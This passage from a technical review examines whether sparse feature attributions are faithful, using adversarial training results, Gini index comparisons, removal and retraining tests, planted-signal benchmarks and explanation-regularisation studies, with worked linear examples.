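$$\max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(a(x)-a(x')\big)/a(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \text{a small constant}\big)}.$$

Here a is the attribution, z is the list of class scores before they become probabilities, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Adversarial training raised the value for plain gradients from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that explanations can change even when the output hardly does.

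However, both parts of the fraction put adversarially trained networks at a disadvantage. Adversarial training tends to reduce the denominator, which is the change in the class scores, so the fraction rises if the attribution changes as much as before.

The numerator divides the change in each entry by the entry itself, which penalises sparse attributions. Adding 0.01 to every entry of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) doubles three of them and gives a numerator of 1.73. Adding 0.01 to every entry of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) gives 0.08. By this measure, the sparse attribution is over 20 times less stable, although every entry in both changed by the same amount.

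Sparsity can't be the whole explanation. Bhusal and colleagues added a block to the network that blurs its internal feature maps. On Fashion-MNIST, this lowered the value from 13.12 to 11.77 while the Gini index hardly changed (0.74 to 0.73). On CIFAR-10, the value fell only from 2.55 to 2.54. Some differences are also within the uncertainty of the figures. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the blurred network's value is 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, a gap almost as large as the effect of adversarial training (4.25 to 4.48).

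Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether the maps gave sufficient information. The adversarially trained network's maps scored 2.99 out of 5, or 3.33 with blurring, compared with 2.08 for ordinary training. In their comments, students often described the unblurred maps as sharper but incomplete. The ratings measure plausibility, so they do not show whether the maps are more faithful.

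### Less sparse attributions on traffic signs

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) report cases where adversarial training had the opposite effect. They trained networks to recognise American traffic signs (the LISA dataset) and German ones (GTSRB). The table shows the change in the Gini index relative to ordinary training.

| Dataset and network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
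|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, VGG-16 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| LISA, ResNet-18, ε = 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.03 |

The standard setting was ε = 0.01. All nine values for LISA are negative, and all three for GTSRB are positive. Suwal and colleagues do not report repeated runs, but their pruning experiments give a rough idea of the random variation. Removing a small share of ResNet-18's weights and retraining it changed the index by between −0.02 and +0.03. Most of the changes in the table are no larger than 0.03 in size, so they could be due to chance, although the consistent sign on LISA makes that less likely.

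The size of the perturbation does not explain the conflict well. Chalasani and colleagues got a clear gain on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255, or about 0.004, which is smaller than Suwal and colleagues' 0.01 if they also scaled pixels from 0 to 1. Bhusal and colleagues used ε = 0.1, about 25 times as large as 1/255. They raised the index for integrated gradients by 0.10, compared with 0.081 at the smaller ε, and lost about 10 points of accuracy, compared with 0.57. Increasing ε to 0.1 did not produce a gain on LISA either.

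The amount of robustness the network gained may matter more than ε. In Bhusal and colleagues' results, accuracy under attack rose by 58 points on Fashion-MNIST, 50 on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNette, and the Gini index of the gradient rose by 0.20, 0.19 and 0.02 respectively. Three datasets are not enough to establish a pattern. Suwal and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, so their adversarial training may have added little robustness. That would explain why sparsity failed to increase better than it would explain a decrease.

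The data are a more likely cause, since VGG-16 gave opposite results on LISA and GTSRB with the same ε. Suwal and colleagues suggest that the low resolution of traffic-sign images is responsible, but attributions became sparser on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are at most 32 pixels wide.

A different property of the data could reverse the effect even in a linear model. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1, feature 1 always equals 0.05y, and features 2, 3 and 4 each equal y plus independent noise of the same moderate size. Least-squares regression uses only feature 1, because 20 times that feature equals the label. The model's gradient is (20, 0, 0, 0), which has a Gini index of 0.75.

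If an attack can change each feature by up to 0.1, each unit of weight on feature 1 reduces the error by at most 0.05 but lets the attack add 0.1 to it, so the best weight is zero. The other three features are equally useful and share the weight equally, and the Gini index falls to 0.25. This agrees with the theorem of Chalasani and colleagues, because the feature that disappears is the weak one. Both the ordinary model's sparse attribution and the adversarially trained model's more even one are correct. It is unknown whether the traffic-sign networks changed in this way, but faint details that identify a sign would correspond to feature 1, and the sign's large areas of colour to the other three features.

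The sparsity measure cannot explain the opposite signs on LISA and GTSRB, because Suwal and colleagues used the Gini index for both. However, their printed formula omits the absolute values. Applied literally to signed gradients, it can exceed 1. For example, it gives the list (−1, −1, 1, 1) a score of 1.5 instead of 0. The omission may only be a slip, since Bhusal and Rastogi worked on both studies and the later one states that absolute values are taken first.

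How sparse a heatmap looks may not match its Gini index. In Suwal and colleagues' experiments on LISA, adversarial training with ε = 0.1 produced heatmaps that looked sparser than those from ordinary training, but the reported Gini index was slightly lower, which indicates less sparsity. A heatmap is usually scaled to its brightest pixel, so a few extreme values can make the rest look black, whereas the index takes every pixel into account. The mismatch may also come from comparing different networks, since the heatmaps are from VGG-16 and the index values, according to their caption, are from ResNet-18.

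## Tests of faithfulness: what sparse explanations leave out

A high Gini index shows that an explanation is short, but not that it is faithful. Testing faithfulness means changing the input or the training data and observing how the model responds. Interpreting the result also requires knowing whether someone shortened the explanation of a fixed model or a penalty produced a different model.

### Shortening an explanation and changing the model

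A linear model with the coefficients (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1). With a baseline of zeros, its exact attributions equal its coefficients. An explanation that keeps only the top score accounts for 40% of the change in output and omits the 60% that still comes from the other three features. Rescaling the remaining score to 1 restores the correct sum, but (1, 0, 0, 0) implies that the output would be 0 without feature 1, when it would be 0.6.

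How much a shortened explanation leaves out depends on the model. The top score accounts for 97% of the output of F but only 25% of the output of G. If a reader uses a shortened list to predict what happens when some features of a linear model are set to zero, the error is at most the sum of the absolute values of the discarded scores. Discarding scores is therefore safe only if they are small in total, and even a hundred scores of 0.005 add up to 0.5. If the top score for G belongs to income and one of the scores of 0.2 belongs to postcode, an auditor who checks the shortened explanation for postcode will not see that it accounts for a fifth of the output.

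An ℓ1 penalty during training changes the model itself. In the mathematical analysis, the lasso turned the coefficients (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.2, 0, 0, 0). The new model's attribution is also (0.2, 0, 0, 0), and it omits nothing because features 2, 3 and 4 no longer affect the output.

The new model instead loses predictive accuracy. If the old model was exactly right and the features are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, the target has a variance of 0.28, and the new model's mean squared error is 0.16, or 57% of that variance. Ignoring three useful features causes 0.12 of the error, and shrinking the first coefficient causes the other 0.04. The Neural LASSO's lower AUC on newsgroup posts is a loss of the same kind.

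A sparse explanation can be faithful to the penalised model but wrong about the unpenalised model it replaced. This matters if a company trains a sparse network to produce readable explanations but makes decisions with a more accurate network.

Both losses can also occur together. A penalised network rarely has gradients of exactly zero, so showing only its ten largest still leaves out part of the explanation.

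### The smaller of two inputs

A sparse gradient can mislead even if nobody has shortened it. Consider $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3), where the output is 1. A small change in $x_2$ has no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0), which leaves out the second feature. Yet setting either feature to 0 lowers the output to 0.

| Attribution at (1, 3) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
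| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output when only this feature is set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley method | ½ | ½ | 1 |

If the two inputs are scores for an applicant's income and collateral, the gradient correctly shows only that more collateral would not help this applicant. Collateral still played a part in the decision, because without it the applicant's result would be 0.

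No single row of the table fully describes even this simple function. The Shapley method credits both features with ½ each, but a reader could take this to mean that half of the output would remain without one of them. The removal effects show that each feature is necessary, but they add up to twice the actual change in output.

An ℓ1 gradient penalty does not prevent this problem. The minimum of d positive features has one nonzero gradient entry at every input, except at ties. Its gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 1, the same as for the function $x_1$, and its effective number of features is 1. But setting any of the d features to zero makes the output zero. A network can therefore have the sparsest possible gradient almost everywhere while depending on every feature.

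The maximum has the opposite problem, because its sparse gradient omits a feature that can substitute for the one it includes. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (3, 2.9), the gradient is again (1, 0), but setting feature 1 to zero lowers the output only from 3 to 2.9, because feature 2 is then the maximum.

### Correlated features that would serve as well

When two features are correlated, one may be a substitute for the other in the data but not in the model. Suppose postcode and neighbourhood income have a correlation of 0.95, and the bank's network uses only postcode after training with an ℓ1 penalty. An attribution that names only postcode is then faithful to the network, even though the choice between two such features is close to arbitrary, as Zou and Hastie observed for the lasso.

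Now suppose that a regulator bans the use of postcode. The bank trains a new network, which uses neighbourhood income instead. If both features are normally distributed and each network approves the half of applicants with the higher values, the two networks disagree about a share of

$$\frac{\arccos(0.95)}{\pi} \approx 0.10$$

of applicants. The ban changes only one decision in ten, and nothing in the first explanation suggested that it would change so few.

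The first explanation was faithful, since it correctly described how the first network made its decisions. But the regulator needed to know which other features could produce nearly the same decisions. A model that used both features would have revealed part of the answer, but a sparsity penalty makes such a model less likely.

### Removing features from the input

A common test of faithfulness removes features in the order of their scores and records how far the output falls. With N features, the average fall is

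$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x) - f\big(x^{(i)}\big)\Big],$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the input without the first i features in the chosen order. The name stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Comprehensiveness removes the highest-ranked features first, so a high value is good. Sufficiency removes the lowest-ranked features first, so a low value is good.

The table applies both versions to three linear models at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), using their exact attributions.

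| Coefficients | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.985 | 0.265 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.625 | 0.625 |

All three attributions are perfectly faithful, but the sparsest model gets the best scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show the same problem with two linear models whose exact attributions have a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and 0.90. They also measured the highest comprehensiveness that any ranking could reach, which on one dataset averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. They found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared models by these scores.

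A higher comprehensiveness score is therefore a weak defence of sparse training. If a penalty raises the score from 0.625 to 0.985, the model has become sparser, but its explanations may be no more faithful than before.

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. The exact attributions of the first two models in the table then both get 1. For the even model, every ranking gives 0.625, so the rescaled score is undefined (0/0). This is reasonable because no ranking of equally important features is better than another.

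Removal tests of this kind also depend only on the order of the scores. If somebody reported the attribution of F as (0.2503, 0.2499, 0.2499, 0.2499), comprehensiveness would still be 0.985, so the test would not detect the flattening that consistency training can cause. It would also not detect a change from (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0, 0, 0), because feature 1 still ranks first and the order of the other three makes no difference.

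Another weakness is that removal creates inputs unlike any in the training data. A network may misclassify a photograph with grey holes even if the holes cover nothing important. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altered data, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method, so they derived their own method from axioms.

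### Removing features and training again

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced *Remove and Retrain*, a test that removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test example and trains a new network on what is left. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed features carried information that the remaining ones could not replace. The test takes a lot of computation. The original experiments trained five networks for each combination of attribution method and share of features removed.

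If several features carry the same information, accuracy after retraining may not fall until all of them are removed. Suppose features 1 and 2 are identical and the original network uses only feature 1. The attribution (1, 0) is correct, but when feature 1 is removed, the retrained network uses feature 2 and accuracy stays the same. The test would rate a faithful explanation as worthless. As *GANMEX* (2020) points out, retraining measures how well a method finds the important features of the dataset more than how well it explains a particular model.

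For the regulator in the postcode example, this is an advantage. Retraining without postcode would show directly that another feature can take its place.

Redundancy can have a large effect in image data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed when they were selected using integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backpropagation. Accuracy fell earlier with four other methods, so redundancy is not the whole explanation. The paper suggests that smooth maps may have an advantage, and smoothing one method's maps did improve its result. A likely reason is that selecting pixels with a smooth map removes whole patches, whereas removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry much the same information. Tests that use retraining can therefore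 put sparse attributions at a disadvantage, while comprehensiveness favours sparse models.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) compared the two ends of the ranking. They trained one network on images that kept only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that kept only the lowest-ranked, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average.

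For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients predicted the class better than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks the difference was positive, and it grew with the size of the attack used in training. These results are subject to the limits of retraining because the retrained networks receive only the pixels. Shah and colleagues therefore then tested gradients on data where they knew which features mattered.

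### Planted signals

Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed square pattern that carries no information about the class. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

A faithful attribution should therefore highlight the digit alone. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, whereas those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. They call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images.

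Their theorem describes the same effect in a simpler problem. Each input has d blocks of features, and one block from the first half carries the label. For a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, they prove that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient of the same size on every block in the first half and zero on the second half. Networks of width 10,000 behaved this way in a test with ten features, although the theorem does not show that every classifier with the largest possible margin does.

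This is the problem from the mathematical analysis in which each input has one relevant feature, and here an even attribution arises without any consistency constraint. Whether that attribution is degenerate depends on what it is meant to explain. The gradient may correctly describe what would happen if another feature became active. But when all the other features are zero, as in the test with ten features, only the active one contributes to the prediction, and multiplying the gradient by the input would identify it.

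A small calculation shows why adversarial training can help. Let one of five features be 1 or −1 and the other four be 0, and let the class be the sign of the active feature. The function $x_1 + \dots + x_5$ classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five features. But an attack that can change each feature by 0.35 lowers the margin from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so every prediction becomes wrong. Now replace each feature by

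$$s(x_i) = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - 0.35,\ 0)$$

before adding them up. The attack can no longer do anything with the four inactive features, and the margin only falls from 0.65 to 0.30. The gradient of the new function is nonzero only for the active feature, so robustness and a faithful gradient go together in this case. Shah and colleagues found the same change when they trained a network on their ten features against perturbations of size 0.35.

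Adebayo, Stanton and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying regularization schemes that make feature attributions faithful*, compared several training methods on protein sequences, each 40 amino acids long. Sequences in one class contained a planted signal, a run of at least six amino acids of a certain type. Every sequence also contained a distractor, a run of six that mixed amino acids of that type with others. The distractor therefore did not help tell the classes apart.

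To check what the networks had learned, the design required their accuracy to be close to 100% and to stay the same when the distractor was removed. Adebayo and colleagues then took as many of the highest-ranked positions as there were in the signal and measured what share of them belonged to it. With a signal of six positions, a random ranking would give 0.15. The table shows their averages for a convolutional network on one of three tasks, at the lower strength where they tried two.

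| Training | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| Dropout | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Weight decay | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Random noise on the inputs | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial training | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The pattern for gradients was similar in the other two tasks. Weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped little or not at all, whereas noise and adversarial training helped a great deal.

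The study's exact figures may be unreliable. Its text gives 0.12 for the gradient of ordinary networks, but its table gives 0.41. The table also has identical results for two strengths of adversarial training in all 12 cells, and for two strengths of noise in 11 of 12, which may be a copying error.

The integrated gradients column shows that one can explain an ordinary network quite faithfully by changing the attribution method, without retraining the network. With integrated gradients, adversarial training improves the score only from 0.86 to 0.89.

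Planted signals also have a limit, because the experimenter knows which features carry the information but not how many of them the network uses. Suppose a network uses only three of the six signal positions and its attribution ranks those three at the top. The other three places in the top six would be filled at random, so the expected score would be about 0.54 even though the explanation is perfect. A network trained to be sparse is especially likely to use only some of the signal positions. The random-feature test in the consistency experiments avoids this problem but provides less information, because the experimenters knew only which features were useless.

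### Matching explanations to marked evidence

Several studies test explanation constraints in general rather than ℓ1 penalties. They train networks to give explanations that match marked evidence, then check whether the networks use that evidence.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The explanation loss compared the model's attributions with the words that people had marked as relevant. For attention, the target divided the weight equally among the marked words, so the loss favoured spreading attention evenly across them.

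The table shows how well different attribution methods ranked marked words above unmarked ones; a random ranking scores 50. "Attention" uses only the last layer, while the other methods use all or most of the network. In the middle column, training minimised the sum of the task loss and an explanation loss on attention. In the last column, the explanation loss applied to attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and training had to bring that loss close to its lowest attainable value.

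| Attribution method | No constraint | Attention, joint losses | Attention rollout, strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

The joint losses greatly changed the attention weights but barely affected the results of the other explanation methods, apart from a modest rise for ALTI. The most likely explanation is that the network moved its attention to the marked words in the last layer while lower layers kept using other words. An auditor who saw only the attention weights would have concluded that training had succeeded.

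With the strict limit on attention rollout, the explanations from all the methods moved towards the marked words, so the network itself had probably changed. Its F-score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the test set and also fell on reviews from four other sources, so the marked words evidently did not contain all the useful evidence. By contrast, the network trained with the joint losses scored slightly better than the ordinary one on those other reviews. Better predictions on new data therefore do not prove that a network has learned to use the marked evidence.

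*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a network that suggests diagnosis codes from hospital records. Training the network's attention to match marked passages raised the overlap between attention and those passages from 36.6 to 42.2, again measured as an F-score. For gradient × input, the overlap rose only from 31.6 to 32.0, well within the variation between training runs.

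In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured behaviour as well as explanations. The task is to identify an item of clothing shown on an unrelated background. They added one of three shortcuts to the images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that tends to appear with the item, or a tint over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the main test, it matched only at random.

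Two of their losses constrain attributions. One penalises

$$\big\|\,a \odot (1 - M)\,\big\|_1,$$

where a is the attribution, scaled so that its entries are non-negative and sum to 1, and M is 1 on the item and 0 elsewhere. Despite the ℓ1 norm, this is not a general sparsity penalty. It equals the share of the attribution outside the item, so one pixel on the item and an even spread over the whole item both give 0. The other loss rewards cosine similarity with M, which is highest when the attribution is even across the item. If the item covers 100 pixels, an attribution to just one of them has a similarity of only 0.1.

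The constraints raised the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy in the main test by at most 1.6 points. The 1.6 may be slightly too high, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each constraint's strength by its accuracy on that same test. Explanations from gradient-based methods, which resemble the one in the loss, improved more than those from methods that cover parts of the image. Training on extra copies of the images with everything but the item blanked out, which changes the evidence available to the network instead of its explanation, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

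The faithfulness score compares removing the highest-ranked pixels first with removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the prediction stays the same through the first $i$ steps in the highest-first order, and 0 otherwise. Define $l_i$ in the same way for the lowest-first order. The score sums the differences $l_i - h_i$ over all $n$ steps, each multiplied by $\left(1 - \tfrac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$ so that early steps count most. Neither constraint reliably improved this score. It rose in some settings, mainly for gradient-based explanations, and fell in others. In one case, a combination of several losses improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the item and moved the explanations towards the item, but the score fell.

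Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation had moved further towards the item than the network's behaviour had. But the faithfulness score may also have fallen because the network had become less sparse. Suppose the models F and G predict "yes" when their output is at least 0.6, and we remove one feature at a time from the input (1, 1, 1, 1). With exact attributions, F scores 1.55 and G scores 0, because for G both removal orders change the prediction at the same step. A network that relies on one small coloured square resembles F, while one that uses a whole item of clothing is closer to G. The lack of a gain in faithfulness is therefore less certain than the small gain in accuracy, which does not depend on attributions.

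### Whether sparse training makes a model easier to explain

A defender of ℓ1 penalties can reply that these problems mostly concern explanations of models that use many features. If training produces a model that actually uses only a few, a short explanation can be complete. Keeping only the top score loses 60% of the output for the coefficients (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), 3% for F and nothing for a model that uses one feature. The loss of accuracy is also visible before anyone uses the model, whereas a reader cannot see what a shortened explanation has left out.

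The five-feature example supports this reply. If both functions must output 1 for the positive class, the gradient's ℓ1 norm is 5 for the plain sum and 1.54 for the version with thresholds. An ℓ1 gradient penalty therefore favours the version with thresholds, whose gradient is nonzero only for the right feature. But a squared penalty also favours it, by 2.37 to 5. A threshold of 0.001 would also satisfy a gradient penalty at the training points, but it would leave the network sensitive to any larger change in the inactive features. Resisting an attack of size 0.35 requires a flat region wide enough to cover changes of that size.

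The best experimental support for an ℓ1 gradient penalty comes from adversarial training. Adebayo and colleagues trained against an attack with a separate limit on each feature, which approximates such a penalty. This raised the gradient's score from 0.41 to 0.99. The evidence is indirect because neither they nor Shah and colleagues trained a network with an explicit ℓ1 gradient penalty.

It is also unclear whether sparsity caused the improvement. Adding random noise to the inputs brought the score to 0.81, and in a linear model with squared error, noise acts like a squared penalty, which favours even spreading. Shah and colleagues found more faithful gradients with ℓ2-limited attacks as well, although Lunk and colleagues found that such attacks barely change how concentrated the gradients are. A network that responds more smoothly to changes in its input may have gradients that describe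 it better, whether or not they are sparse.

Evidence from text is weaker. One method in Edin and colleagues' medical coding study comes close to sparse training. It uses an ℓ1 penalty to find a mask that hides about 90% of the input, and trains the network to give the same answer from the rest. With this method, the overlap between gradient × input and the marked passages rose from 31.6 to 33.1. The overlap was 33.0 with an ℓ2 gradient penalty and 31.4 with adversarial training that put a separate limit on each number in the words' internal vectors. Edin and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the improved networks relied on fewer irrelevant words.

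A direct test would be to train some networks with an ℓ1 gradient penalty and others with a squared one, all to the same accuracy on data with a planted signal. The next step would be to change each network's inputs by more than a tiny amount and check whether the features with small gradients had little effect.
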